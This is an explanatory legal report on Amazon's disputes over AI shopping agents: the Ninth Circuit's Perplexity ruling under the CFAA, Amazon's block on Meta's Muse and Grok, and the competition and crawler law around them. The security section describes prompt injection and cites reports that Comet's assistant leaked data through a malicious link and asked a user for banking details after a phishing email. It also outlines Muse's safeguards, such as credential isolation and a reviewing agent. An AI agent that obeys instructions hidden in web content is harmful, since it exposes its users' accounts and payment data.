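The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech, supported Perplexity, more out of concern for research than for shopping. The Knight Institute explains that journalists and researchers study online platforms with scrapers, browser extensions and AI tools, which often depend on volunteers who share access to their own accounts. For example, volunteers might install an extension that records which advertisements a social network shows them. On Amazon's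 reading of the CFAA, a network that disliked the research could revoke permission for the extension, and the extension's makers would then risk liability if they carried on, even though every volunteer had agreed.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a separate brief with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations. The EFF says it told the court that a CFAA violation requires unauthorized access and that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, so it has an interest in courts treating a browser as its user's tool.

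The court also received briefs from trade associations. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) lists groups representing retailers, airlines, news publishers and software companies. These groups' members run many of the websites that agents visit.

At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction. Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reports that the judge also noted that Congress had passed the law long before today's AI existed.

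### Why the panel thought the user enters Amazon's store

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Eric Tung and District Judge John Hinderaker. They acknowledged that there was little or no case law on who is responsible for what an AI agent does.

The panel first found no direct contact between Perplexity's computers and Amazon's. It then considered whether Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to access Amazon's servers, and concluded that the user accesses them, "with the help of the Assistant". Perplexity may receive screenshots and send back instructions, but those activities "by themselves" do not amount to entering Amazon's computers.

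The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and the panel read that word to mean a person. The court wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

A three-judge panel can't normally overrule an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, so the judges had to explain why *Power Ventures* was different. They said it was mostly about authorization and had not examined access at any length. They also considered *BrandTotal*, the case Amazon had cited on losses, because it involved a browser extension that collected data from Facebook pages:

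| Case | What the software did | What contacted the website's servers | Outcome on the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* (2016) | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | The company's own systems | The company was liable |
| *BrandTotal* (2022) | Collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user | The user's browser | The extension did not access Facebook's servers |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | Read pages and clicked through them as instructed | The user's browser | Perplexity probably did not access Amazon's servers |

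The Assistant falls between the two earlier products. It does much more than copy a page that has already loaded, but like the extension, it works through the user's browser, which the panel treated as decisive.

The weakest part of the reasoning is the step from "the Assistant is a tool" to "the user is the one using it". A company counts as a person under the CFAA, so Perplexity could also break the law using a tool. The shopper chose the goal, but software on Perplexity's servers determined which clicks to make. The panel could reasonably decide that choosing the goal matters more, though the word "access" doesn't settle the question.

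The rule of lenity gave the judges another reason to favour Perplexity. Under this rule, courts resolve genuine doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. It matters in a civil case like this one because the CFAA uses the same words for crimes and civil claims. The panel feared that if Perplexity was an intruder, its users might be criminally liable for helping it. It thought Congress probably did not want an anti-hacking law to cover people shopping with an AI browser.

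The ruling doesn't entirely remove this serious concern. If the woman looking for a kettle is the one who accesses Amazon under the ruling, Amazon could try to argue that she lacks authorization when she uses a forbidden agent. Goldman raises this possibility in comments published with McCarthy's post. *Van Buren* should give her a good defence, since she is entitled to see everything in her own account, and breaking a rule about how to look at it is very different from entering an area that is off limits.

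#### The California claim

Amazon also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which covers people who access a computer without permission or cause someone else to do so. The act's definition of access includes "causing input to" a computer. But the panel held that the two claims "rise and fall together", because the user both accesses Amazon and causes the access.

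This is harder to accept than the ruling on the federal law. When Perplexity's server sends an instruction to click and the click sends a request to Amazon, Perplexity has arguably caused input to Amazon's computer, even though the shopper has caused it too.

#### Harm and the public interest

To keep its injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that the order served the public. The panel found its evidence of harm weak. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges thought that shoppers who had chosen to use it would blame the Assistant for a bad choice. Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks that Amazon described, according to the legal technology company HaystackID. The court also said an injunction "would impair consumer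 choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### Security, disclosure and advertising

Amazon's security concern is more convincing than the evidence it presented. An agent that reads web pages is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a page or link and the agent follows it as an instruction. Attackers have good reason to target an agent that is signed in to an account with a stored credit card. Kaba cites press reports from 2025 that a single click on a malicious link could make Comet's assistant steal data, and that Comet had followed a link in an obvious phishing email and asked its user for banking details.

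Amazon also says Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Perplexity told Insurance Journal (2025) that users' credentials stay on their own computers and never reach its servers. Both statements could be true, because a company may collect less than its terms allow. But keeping a password on the user's computer doesn't protect the rest of the account. If the Assistant takes a screenshot of an order page, the image could easily include the shopper's address and past purchases.

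These risks are a good reason to label agents. If Amazon could tell when an agent was shopping, it could ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, or limit what agents can do after a new attack is discovered. Perplexity could add a name to the user agent string with almost no engineering work.

But Amazon told the court that a label would also let it block the Assistant, so Perplexity could not count on keeping access if it labeled the Assistant honestly. Amazon's argument would be stronger if it had offered to admit any company's agent that met published security standards. In its letter, Amazon invited AI companies to talk, and the 2024 agreement allowed for a deal, but neither commits Amazon to admitting anyone.

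Perplexity's strongest argument is that the customer should be able to decide how she shops. She has an Amazon account, she pays for what she buys, and she could do everything the Assistant does with her own mouse. If a shop can forbid a program that clicks for her, it might also be able to forbid one that hides advertisements or reads the page aloud. Amazon answers that it owns the store and designs it to show reviews, delivery dates and recommendations that an agent may skip. For example, Kaba says Comet doesn't offer customers the option to add an item to a delivery they are already expecting.

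Perplexity also says Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier. Perplexity's lawyers discussed the case on the legal podcast Law, disrupted, and the programme's description says Amazon objected because agents may bypass its advertising and its attempts to sell customers extra products. Amazon does have a lot of advertising to protect. But a court can't determine who accessed a computer from a selfish motive, and even a company that sold no advertisements would have reason to worry about software acting secretly in its customers' accounts. The motive is more relevant to the public interest, because blocking Comet would also keep customers away from a competitor to Alexa for Shopping.

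### What the ruling leaves open

The panel limited its holding to access under the CFAA, the Assistant and the evidence so far, writing that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." At this stage it had to decide only whether Amazon was likely to win. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not address whether Perplexity acted without authorization or whether Amazon had shown enough loss. *Power Ventures* therefore remains good law on a website's right to revoke permission, and a company that does access the site can still violate the CFAA by ignoring that revocation.

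A lot now depends on where an agent runs. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that developers avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. If Perplexity ran the woman's browser in its own data centre, she could make the same request and buy the same kettle, but Perplexity's computer would contact Amazon's. The panel left open the possibility that this would count as access by Perplexity.

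The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest criticises the ruling for making this the test just as AI companies are moving agents from users' computers to their own servers. The criticism is fair, because a shopper may not know where her agent runs, and the security risks Amazon describes remain when it runs on her laptop. But developers can check whether a product meets this test before they launch it, which would be harder under a vague standard of "control".

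The panel suggested, however, that a company might count as the one accessing a site if its agent had more autonomy and took less direction from the user. The Assistant already decides which result to open and which button to press, and Amazon had argued that it acts on its own, much like an efficient human shopper. An agent that orders new filters every six months without being asked each time would be harder to describe as the shopper's tool, even if it ran on her own computer.

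Goldman thinks such questions will produce inconsistent rulings and high legal costs, because the line between providing software and being the legally relevant actor is "undefined and currently invisible". He compares the ruling with two older cases. In *Cablevision*, a television company stored recordings on its own equipment, but a court held that the customers who pressed the record button had made the copies. By contrast, Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce seats. *Cablevision* is a copyright case, but under its reasoning, a user could be the actor even when the provider owns the machine, so a future court might consider it irrelevant where the agent runs.

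Amazon's Buy for Me could be more exposed than Comet under the August ruling. The customer never leaves Amazon's app, so the agent probably runs on Amazon's servers and contacts the other shop's servers directly. If so, Amazon would find it harder than Perplexity did to argue that only the customer had accessed them. The shop would still have to show that Amazon lacked authorization, which is difficult when anyone can open the checkout page. A crawler, such as the one in the World Product Graph plan, has no user who could be responsible for the access, so the argument is mainly about authorization, as it was in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*.

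### The rehearing petition and the amended complaint

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. It argued that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). Amazon warned that website owners would lose the ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". It also called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

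The complaint about deference is probably the stronger of the two. Where the Assistant runs and who directs it are partly questions of fact, and appeals courts usually defer somewhat to trial judges on those. But Chesney's short order gave the panel few findings on them to defer to. The court rejected the petition on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, so the August ruling stands.

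Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, just after it began blocking Meta's Muse. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that conflicts with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation could be very damaging if it concerns how those servers communicate, because the panel relied on the finding that they never contact Amazon's servers directly. Evidence that they did would give Amazon a reason to revive its CFAA claims, which the panel had not dismissed.

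Constantin describes the new complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. The panel left that option open in a footnote, which said its decision "does not impair" Amazon's ability to regulate access through terms of service for its users. With contract claims, Amazon would not have to argue about who enters a computer, but it would have to show that Perplexity was bound by the contract. Amazon's customers are bound by it, but Amazon is unlikely to want to sue them. Amazon has some basis for arguing that Perplexity is bound too, since Perplexity ran its own Amazon accounts in 2024 and the Agent Terms purport to cover anyone who enables an agent to use the store.

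Amazon could also bring claims that don't depend on Perplexity's consent. WSGR Data Advisor mentions tortious interference, which could apply if Perplexity led customers to break their contracts with Amazon, and trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone else's property, including servers. The case is back in Chesney's court, and as of early December 2026 she is not known to have ruled on the amended complaint.

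## Amazon's block on Meta's Muse and other agents

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, the day before it filed its amended complaint against Perplexity. Meta had launched Muse, a personal assistant that carries out tasks in its users' apps and accounts, twelve days earlier, and it was much more popular than Perplexity's agent. Amazon cited its Conditions of Use for the block and, unlike with Perplexity, didn't go to court.

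### From launch to block

Muse can send emails, book flights and restaurants, and buy things when its user authorises it. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) lists Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify among the services Muse connects to directly. Muse had no agreement to connect to Amazon this way, so it browsed the store's website. According to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026), people downloaded Muse more than 730,000 times in its first five days, and by 18 September it had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's App Store.

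Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. Bishop (2026) first reported the block shortly after 11 p.m. that Sunday, in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. By then, people who had sent Muse to Amazon were seeing a pop-up that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (quoted in Constantin). The pop-up also stated that customers had agreed to those terms.

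A customer who asked Muse to order a kettle from Amazon would have seen this notice instead of a confirmation, but could still have bought the kettle directly. Amazon does not appear to have closed anyone's account for using Muse.

Meta did not respond to questions about the block from Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire. A month later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "not everyone wants to be an early adopter" and that Meta would work with companies on terms that made sense for them (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). However, Meta had earlier refused Amazon's request to be left out.

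### Amazon's reasons and Meta's answers

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that apps that shop for customers should be open about it and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which deal with airlines.

Her comparison fits Perplexity's old Buy with Pro feature better. A delivery app takes the order itself and stands between the restaurant and the diner, much as Perplexity did when it bought goods through its own Amazon accounts. Muse uses the shopper's account, so Amazon still knows who is buying and where to send the parcel, but it doesn't know that software is doing the clicking.

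Amazon also complained that Meta never told it Muse would access the store. Meta hasn't disputed this, and it refused to remove Amazon, so it was continuing without Amazon's permission. The companies disagree about whether Meta needed permission.

Amazon's second complaint is that Muse doesn't identify itself, although the Agent Terms require every agent to put its name in its requests. This is the best supported of the complaints, because Manic, who doesn't work for either company, also found that Muse had no user agent name that a website could single out. Meta could easily add one, but Muse, like Comet, would then be easier to block.

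#### Passwords and payment cards

Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) treats these statements as partly contradictory, but both could be true.

Each user's Muse runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta isolates from the rest of its infrastructure. Meta puts the passwords users supply in secure storage, and the agent can use them to log in without reading them. A second agent, Sentinel, reviews sensitive actions such as purchases and keeps Muse from handling card numbers and credentials directly.

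This design is sensible because Muse couldn't reveal its user's Amazon password even if a malicious web page contained hidden instructions to do so. But Meta would still store the password, which is what Amazon objects to. Hiding the password from Muse also doesn't stop a malicious page from causing it to make a bad purchase, so protection against that depends largely on how well Sentinel works.

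Meta itself could also be a risk. Deutscher reports that Meta can in theory access the data in a user's Muse, and the company's work on a new version suggests the same. Meta is testing the Muse Confidential VM, which should make such access impossible, and plans to release it by the end of 2026.

#### Account pages

Muse can open a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer asks. Amazon told GeekWire that this "amounts to an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts", and in Business Insider it accused Muse of scraping account data. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its store and show customers products without considering their history.

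Amazon objects both that Muse reads a customer's history and that it ignores it, which is a little odd. Muse may read the history only when its user tells it to, and so usually shop without it. In that case, much of what Amazon calls scraping is Muse reading a customer's own records to her at her request. Amazon's worry is more reasonable if Muse keeps copies of what it reads, but neither company has said publicly whether it does.

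No outside researcher appears to have published a test of Muse's safeguards, and no court has heard evidence about them. The descriptions come from Meta, which makes Muse, and from Amazon, which is describing what Muse seems to do when it connects to Amazon's site. Amazon's account calls for some caution because its own expert in the Perplexity case couldn't fully reproduce the security risks Amazon alleged.

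### Why Amazon relied on its contract

On 10 September, ten days before the block, the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its Perplexity ruling. Manic concludes that Amazon turned to its Conditions of Use because it could no longer use the CFAA and had nothing to name in robots.txt.

The notice is consistent with the ruling. The appeals judges had decided that the shopper, not Perplexity, was probably the one entering Amazon's store, and had said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms. If so, a rule against bringing an agent naturally belongs in the shopper's contract with Amazon, and the pop-up reminds her that she agreed to that contract.

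Amazon also doesn't need a court order to block an agent by technical means. It waited four months for an injunction against Perplexity that never took effect, whereas Muse users began seeing the notice at once. The August ruling didn't prevent the block, because the judges had considered only whether Perplexity was likely to have broken anti-hacking laws and hadn't ordered Amazon to serve anybody's agent.

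But Amazon may have a better CFAA claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity. The appeals court relied heavily on the fact that Comet runs on the user's own computer, whereas Muse runs on Meta's cloud platform, according to TechSpot. If the virtual machine there fetches Amazon's pages, Meta's computers contact Amazon's directly, and the judges left open whether that would count as access by the company running the agent. Amazon would still have to show that Meta lacked authorization even though the customer had authorized the access, and a ruling might take another year. Amazon may also prefer not to sue Meta because, as Constantin notes, the two are business partners.

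Robots.txt was poorly suited to blocking Muse, even apart from the missing name. Amazon could have used it to disallow every crawler except those it listed, such as Googlebot, which would nominally have covered Muse. But the file is only a request, AI companies disagree about whether it applies to software acting for a user, and Meta had just turned down a direct request from Amazon.

Amazon hasn't explained how it recognises Muse. It probably helps that Muse runs in the cloud, because requests from a data centre look different from requests from a household internet connection. Meta could try to disguise Muse's requests. Amazon says Perplexity got around its barrier within 24 hours in August 2025, but Meta does not appear to have tried anything similar.

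### Grok, Google and OpenAI

The evidence that Amazon also blocked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, is much weaker. It comes from a screenshot that a user of Musk's social network X posted on 15 October. The warning in the screenshot, as described in DoNews' *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), closely resembles the one shown to Muse users. *Elon Musk hints at launching Amazon competitor* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the user had been relying on a Grok bot to handle Amazon returns.

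Musk responded, "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon", though he announced no plans. He also suggested sending the bot to other shops. The same day he promised that SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, would compensate users if Grok bought the wrong thing or leaked their card details.

Neither article includes confirmation from Amazon. The wording is similar, so Amazon probably showed both groups of users the same standard notice for unauthorised agents. Nobody seems to have disputed the screenshot. InternetUA's September date for the Grok block looks wrong, unless Amazon had been blocking Grok for weeks before a user complained.

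TechSpot says in its headline that Amazon "plans to block" Google's and OpenAI's agents too, and in the article that Amazon is already working on it. Amazon had already used robots.txt to tell both companies' software to stay out in 2025. It is unclear whether Amazon now also actively blocks their agents, as it does Muse. Kitson writes that Amazon actively blocks outside agents in general, but there is no known example of a notice shown to a user of Google's or OpenAI's agent.

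| Software | Amazon's measure | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's shopping agent | Ban in robots.txt | July 2025 | The file is public |
| Perplexity's Comet | Technical barrier, then a lawsuit | August and November 2025 | Amazon's court filings |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT | Ban in robots.txt | November 2025 | The file is public |
| Meta's Muse | Technical block with a notice | September 2026 | Amazon's own statements |
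| xAI's Grok | Apparently the same block | By 15 October 2026 | A user's screenshot |

There is no sign that Amazon has allowed any outside shopping agent onto its site. On 10 November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) still counted it among the retailers blocking agents. But on the October call about Amazon's third-quarter results, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "we anticipate working with horizontal agents", meaning general assistants that shop at many stores. He didn't say which ones, when, or what they would have to do.

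His remark suggests that Amazon wants to decide which agents can access its websites and under what conditions, and doesn't object to agents as such. The published Agent Terms would presumably be the minimum requirement, though meeting them doesn't guarantee access.

### What Amazon stands to lose

Amazon made $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its total revenue, according to Forbes figures cited by TechSpot. Advertising probably makes up a larger share of its profit, because showing an ad costs much less than storing and delivering a product.

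Most of that money depends on people looking at pages, which is why Herrera calls Muse a threat to Amazon. If Muse did click on a sponsored listing for a kettle, the seller might be paying to show an ad to a computer program.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, less than analysts had forecast. Jassy said outside agents weren't the cause and that he expected growth to return to the high teens in the holiday quarter. He is almost certainly right about the cause, because Muse launched only three weeks before the quarter ended and Amazon blocked it for the last ten days.

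#### Amazon's own assistant

Amazon wants its customers to use Alexa for Shopping instead. More than 400 million did so in the twelve months to October, and their interactions with it grew by 570% over the previous year. Jassy also said American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The twelve-month count probably includes people who used the assistant's predecessor, Rufus, because Amazon only launched the assistant under its current name in May. Someone who asked a single question may count as much as someone who uses it every day. The 50% doesn't show that the assistant makes people spend more, because larger orders might lead people to use it. A customer choosing a $900 television has more questions than one reordering toothpaste.

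Jassy expects Amazon's own agent to remain the main one people use to shop at Amazon, because it already has their purchase history, address and payment details. This advantage is real, but it comes partly from Amazon's decision to keep other agents out of the accounts that hold this information.

Amazon's block also makes it harder to test his claim that outside agents are "still not great" and no more convenient than going straight to a shop. An agent that Amazon turns away is bound to be less convenient for someone who wants to buy from Amazon. The claim may still be accurate for shops that admit agents, but Amazon's sales can't be evidence either way while the block is in place.

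#### How much shopping Muse does

Zuckerberg said in October that more than a quarter of Muse's 10 million-plus users were shopping with it, and that their average purchase was above $200. As a rough estimate, 2.5 million people each making one $200 purchase would spend $500 million. Amazon's total revenue is around $680 billion a year, judging by the advertising figures, so Muse's sales would be less than 0.1% of it even if every purchase would otherwise have been made on Amazon.

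Kitson likewise expects the block to have little effect on Amazon's total sales, because most people who use agents have them research products and then decide for themselves what to buy. This use of agents is less reassuring for Amazon's advertising business, since ads are worth most during research, when shoppers can still change their minds.

The current numbers therefore don't explain the block very well, but the rate of growth might. Muse reached 10 million users in about six weeks. If it had ten times as many, all used to getting their recommendations from Meta, Meta would be in a much stronger position to bargain over access, so Amazon has good reason to settle the terms before that happens. Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, since it could be blocking Muse to protect both its customers' passwords and its own income.

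### Could competition law force Amazon to admit agents?

American companies, including monopolists, are generally free to choose whom they deal with. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, but in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

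The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Seattle and San Francisco, set out the exception in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). A refusal to deal can be illegal if:

- the company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement;
- its only conceivable reason was to sacrifice profit now in order to gain more later by excluding competitors;
- it already sells the thing it is refusing to similar customers.

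Meta would struggle to meet the first condition, because Amazon never agreed to deal with Muse. It would also struggle with the second, because Amazon can cite security and its advertising income, and protecting existing income is not a short-term sacrifice. Meta's best argument concerns the last condition. Amazon sells kettles to anyone at the listed price, and Muse's user would pay that price, so Amazon is turning away a full-price sale much as the ski company did. But Amazon can reply that the user is free to buy the kettle herself. Under current case law, Meta would very probably lose.

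It would also have to prove that Amazon has monopoly power, which the FTC is trying to prove in its main case about Amazon's treatment of sellers. That case has not yet gone to trial. An FTC win would make that part of a later claim easier to prove, but it would not by itself require Amazon to admit agents.

#### Complaints so far

Nobody appears to have filed a competition complaint about the blocks, and no American authority has taken a public position on them. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle rivals to its own AI tools, but said so while defending itself against Amazon's lawsuit, not in a claim of its own.

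Two recent official actions concern related issues, but neither addresses Amazon's block on outside agents. FTC (2026) announced on 31 August that the agency and 22 states were suing Amazon over its advertising charges. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* puts the alleged overcharging at more than $20 billion. The case is relevant because agents threaten Amazon's advertising income. In September, TechSpot's *Senators urge FTC to investigate* (2026) reported that senators wanted the FTC to examine whether Amazon's and Walmart's chatbots obscure which products are made in the United States.

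#### The European rules

The European Union's Digital Markets Act is more promising for agent developers, though it wouldn't help them much either. It sets rules in advance for a few very large technology companies, called "gatekeepers", instead of punishing them afterwards, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Markets Act* (2026). The European Commission named Amazon a gatekeeper in 2023 for its marketplace and its advertising business. In June 2026 the Commission said that the act should cover Amazon's cloud service too, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026), but that doesn't directly affect shopping agents.

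As adopted in 2022, the Act requires operating systems and virtual assistants to work with other companies' products. It also requires app stores, search engines and social networks to offer businesses fair terms of access. Neither duty applies to online marketplaces.

Article 6(9) comes closer, entitling a user, or a third party she authorises, to continuous and real-time access to the data she has provided or generated on a gatekeeper's platform. A European shopper could use it to let an agent see her past Amazon orders, but it wouldn't entitle the agent to add items to her basket.

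Ordinary European competition law might go further. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's software for car screens, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company can break the law by keeping another firm's app off its platform, even if the app could survive without it. The ruling applied to platforms developed with outside companies' use in mind. Amazon would argue that it opened its store to shoppers and sellers, but not to other companies' software. It could also defend a refusal on security grounds, which the court accepted as a possible justification.

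*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, concerns competition among AI agents. The authority adopted it before Muse existed, and its opinions are advisory. A European dispute over Muse is unlikely for now, because Meta launched the agent in the United States and has given user figures only for the United States and Canada.

#### Whether there should be a duty

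The case for a duty rests on what agents could do for shoppers. An agent that compares shops is most useful if it can look at all of them, and leaving out the largest one makes a big gap. Shoppers who notice the gap may go back to Amazon's assistant, which Amazon has an obvious interest in using to sell them things from Amazon. The block could then protect Amazon from the kind of price comparison that competition law is meant to encourage.

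The main argument against such a duty is that agents seem to work well enough without access to Amazon. Muse gained most of its first 10 million users while the block was in force, and shopping was still their most common use of it. Walmart and Best Buy have welcomed it. A duty would also leave courts or regulators to decide how much an agent must disclose, who pays when it orders the wrong item, and whether a shop may charge for access. These questions are hard to settle for a product that was less than three months old in early December 2026.

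A narrower duty would be easier to defend. For example, Amazon could be required to admit any agent that identified itself, met a published security standard and had its user's permission. This would address most of the objections to Muse that Amazon gave the press. It would not protect Amazon's $68 billion in advertising revenue, so Amazon would probably still oppose it.

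## When a company may crawl a competitor's public pages

The Perplexity ruling doesn't settle whether Amazon may crawl other retailers' sites, because it treated the shopper as the one entering Amazon's computers. Amazon's crawler for World Product Graph would have no shopper whose access it could share. Amazon's own machines would request each page from the other retailer's server. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of direct access with Comet's arrangement.

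Amazon would therefore have to argue that it had permission or didn't need any. An American shop that objected could also sue for trespass, breach of contract, copyright infringement or circumvention of a technical lock. A European shop could add a claim under a database right that has no American equivalent. Few of the leading cases are about ordinary retailers, so applying them to product pages takes some guesswork.

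### Anti-hacking law and public pages

hiQ Labs, a small data company, used bots to copy public profiles from LinkedIn, the professional network. It used them to predict which employees other firms might recruit and to summarise the skills of a workforce, and sold the results to employers. In May 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and said that any further copying would violate the CFAA. hiQ went to court first. The trial judge ordered LinkedIn to let hiQ's bots in while the case continued. The appeals court upheld that order in 2019 and again, after *Van Buren*, in the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022).

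The judges reasoned that the words "without authorization" make sense only where people normally need permission. If anybody with a browser can open a page, a website that turns one visitor away has banned that visitor, which is different from never having authorized them. The act's history supported this reading. Lawmakers in 1984 had compared the offence to breaking and entering, and the first version of the act covered only computers closed to the public. The law firm Goodwin (2022) explains the result using *Van Buren*'s image of a gate. A password-protected site has a gate that is up for some visitors and down for others, whereas a public page has no gate.

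LinkedIn's robots.txt banned all bots except a few with its express permission, such as Google's. Neither that ban nor LinkedIn's letter changed the outcome.

The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court held only that hiQ had raised "serious questions", which was enough for a temporary order, and its reading of the CFAA binds only federal courts in the western states. Amazon is based in one of those states, but a Boston retailer might prefer to sue locally. The First Circuit, which includes Massachusetts, suggested in *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer* (2003) that a public website could make scraping unauthorized by explicitly forbidding it. *Van Buren* weakened that suggestion but did not clearly reject it, so the question is unsettled outside the west.

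To sue, a shop would also need to have suffered technological harm, such as corrupted files, because the Ninth Circuit reads *Van Buren* as limiting civil claims to that kind of harm. LinkedIn had not alleged any.

Amazon could hardly use *hiQ* to gain access to a retailer's site that blocked its crawler. hiQ won access because LinkedIn's block threatened hiQ's contracts with clients such as eBay and would probably have put the company out of business, and no single retailer's block could do that to Amazon.

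### Trespass on a server

Claims of trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's property, succeeded against crawlers early on. Bidder's Edge ran a website for searching many online auctions at once. After licence talks failed in 1999, eBay blocked its network addresses, but Bidder's Edge kept crawling through other computers that hid the source of its requests. It made about 100,000 requests a day, at most 1.53% of eBay's traffic.

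In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's site while the case continued. eBay had not shown that the crawler slowed its site. But the judge reasoned that Bidder's Edge was using eBay's server capacity, and that if he allowed this, other companies would do the same until the site did slow down.

Three years later, the California Supreme Court made such claims much harder to win. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel said the messages distracted its staff and took time to block. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the court ruled four to three that this was not enough. The owner of a computer has to show that the intruder damaged it or impaired its operation, or threatened to. The court read the *eBay* ruling as a case about threatened overload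 rather than rejecting it.

Also in 2003, a federal judge held in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* that crawling a public website does not by itself cause the harm required for a trespass claim. The Ninth Circuit cited both 2003 decisions in a footnote to *hiQ*, which Frederic Borel (2022) quotes. X Corp., which owns Elon Musk's social network, lost a trespass claim in 2024 for the same reason, according to Zyte, a company that sells scraping services.

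The amount of traffic is therefore crucial, at least in California, where a shop whose website works normally has almost no claim. AI crawlers repeatedly took Xe Iaso's code-hosting server offline. Iaso could probably have met the *Hamidi* test, but it would have been difficult to prove that Amazon sent the requests.

Courts have not settled whether a website owner can still rely on the concern in *eBay* that other companies would imitate the crawler. That looks more likely now that dozens of AI companies run crawlers, but *Hamidi* makes it harder to hold one company responsible for what others might do.

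### Terms of use

The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) suggests that after the Perplexity ruling, companies may rely more on their contracts with users to keep agents out. Because a crawler isn't a customer, a shop first has to show that the crawler's operator agreed to a contract.

hiQ had agreed to one. LinkedIn's User Agreement forbade scraping, and hiQ had accepted it as a LinkedIn user. In November 2022 the trial court ruled that hiQ had broken the agreement, and the two companies then settled, according to Wikiwand's *HiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. Besides scraping, hiQ had paid contractors who used fake accounts to check its data. It accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. The company had won the best-known American rulings in favour of scraping, and it still lost the case.

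#### Meta v. Bright Data

In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen, who had ruled against hiQ, rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. Bright Data had accounts on Facebook and Instagram, whose terms forbade automated collection without permission, but Meta had no evidence that the company had scraped anything while logged in. Chen read the terms as covering what people do as users of Meta's services, so someone who looks at a public page without logging in is only a visitor, even if they have an account. Meta also argued that its ban continued after an account was closed, but Chen would not read the terms as binding former users forever.

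Another company could try to fix this by writing terms that expressly cover visitors, but it would still have to show that the visitor agreed to them. American courts rarely enforce terms linked at the bottom of a page unless the visitor either knew about them or had clear notice of them, and also did something that signalled agreement.

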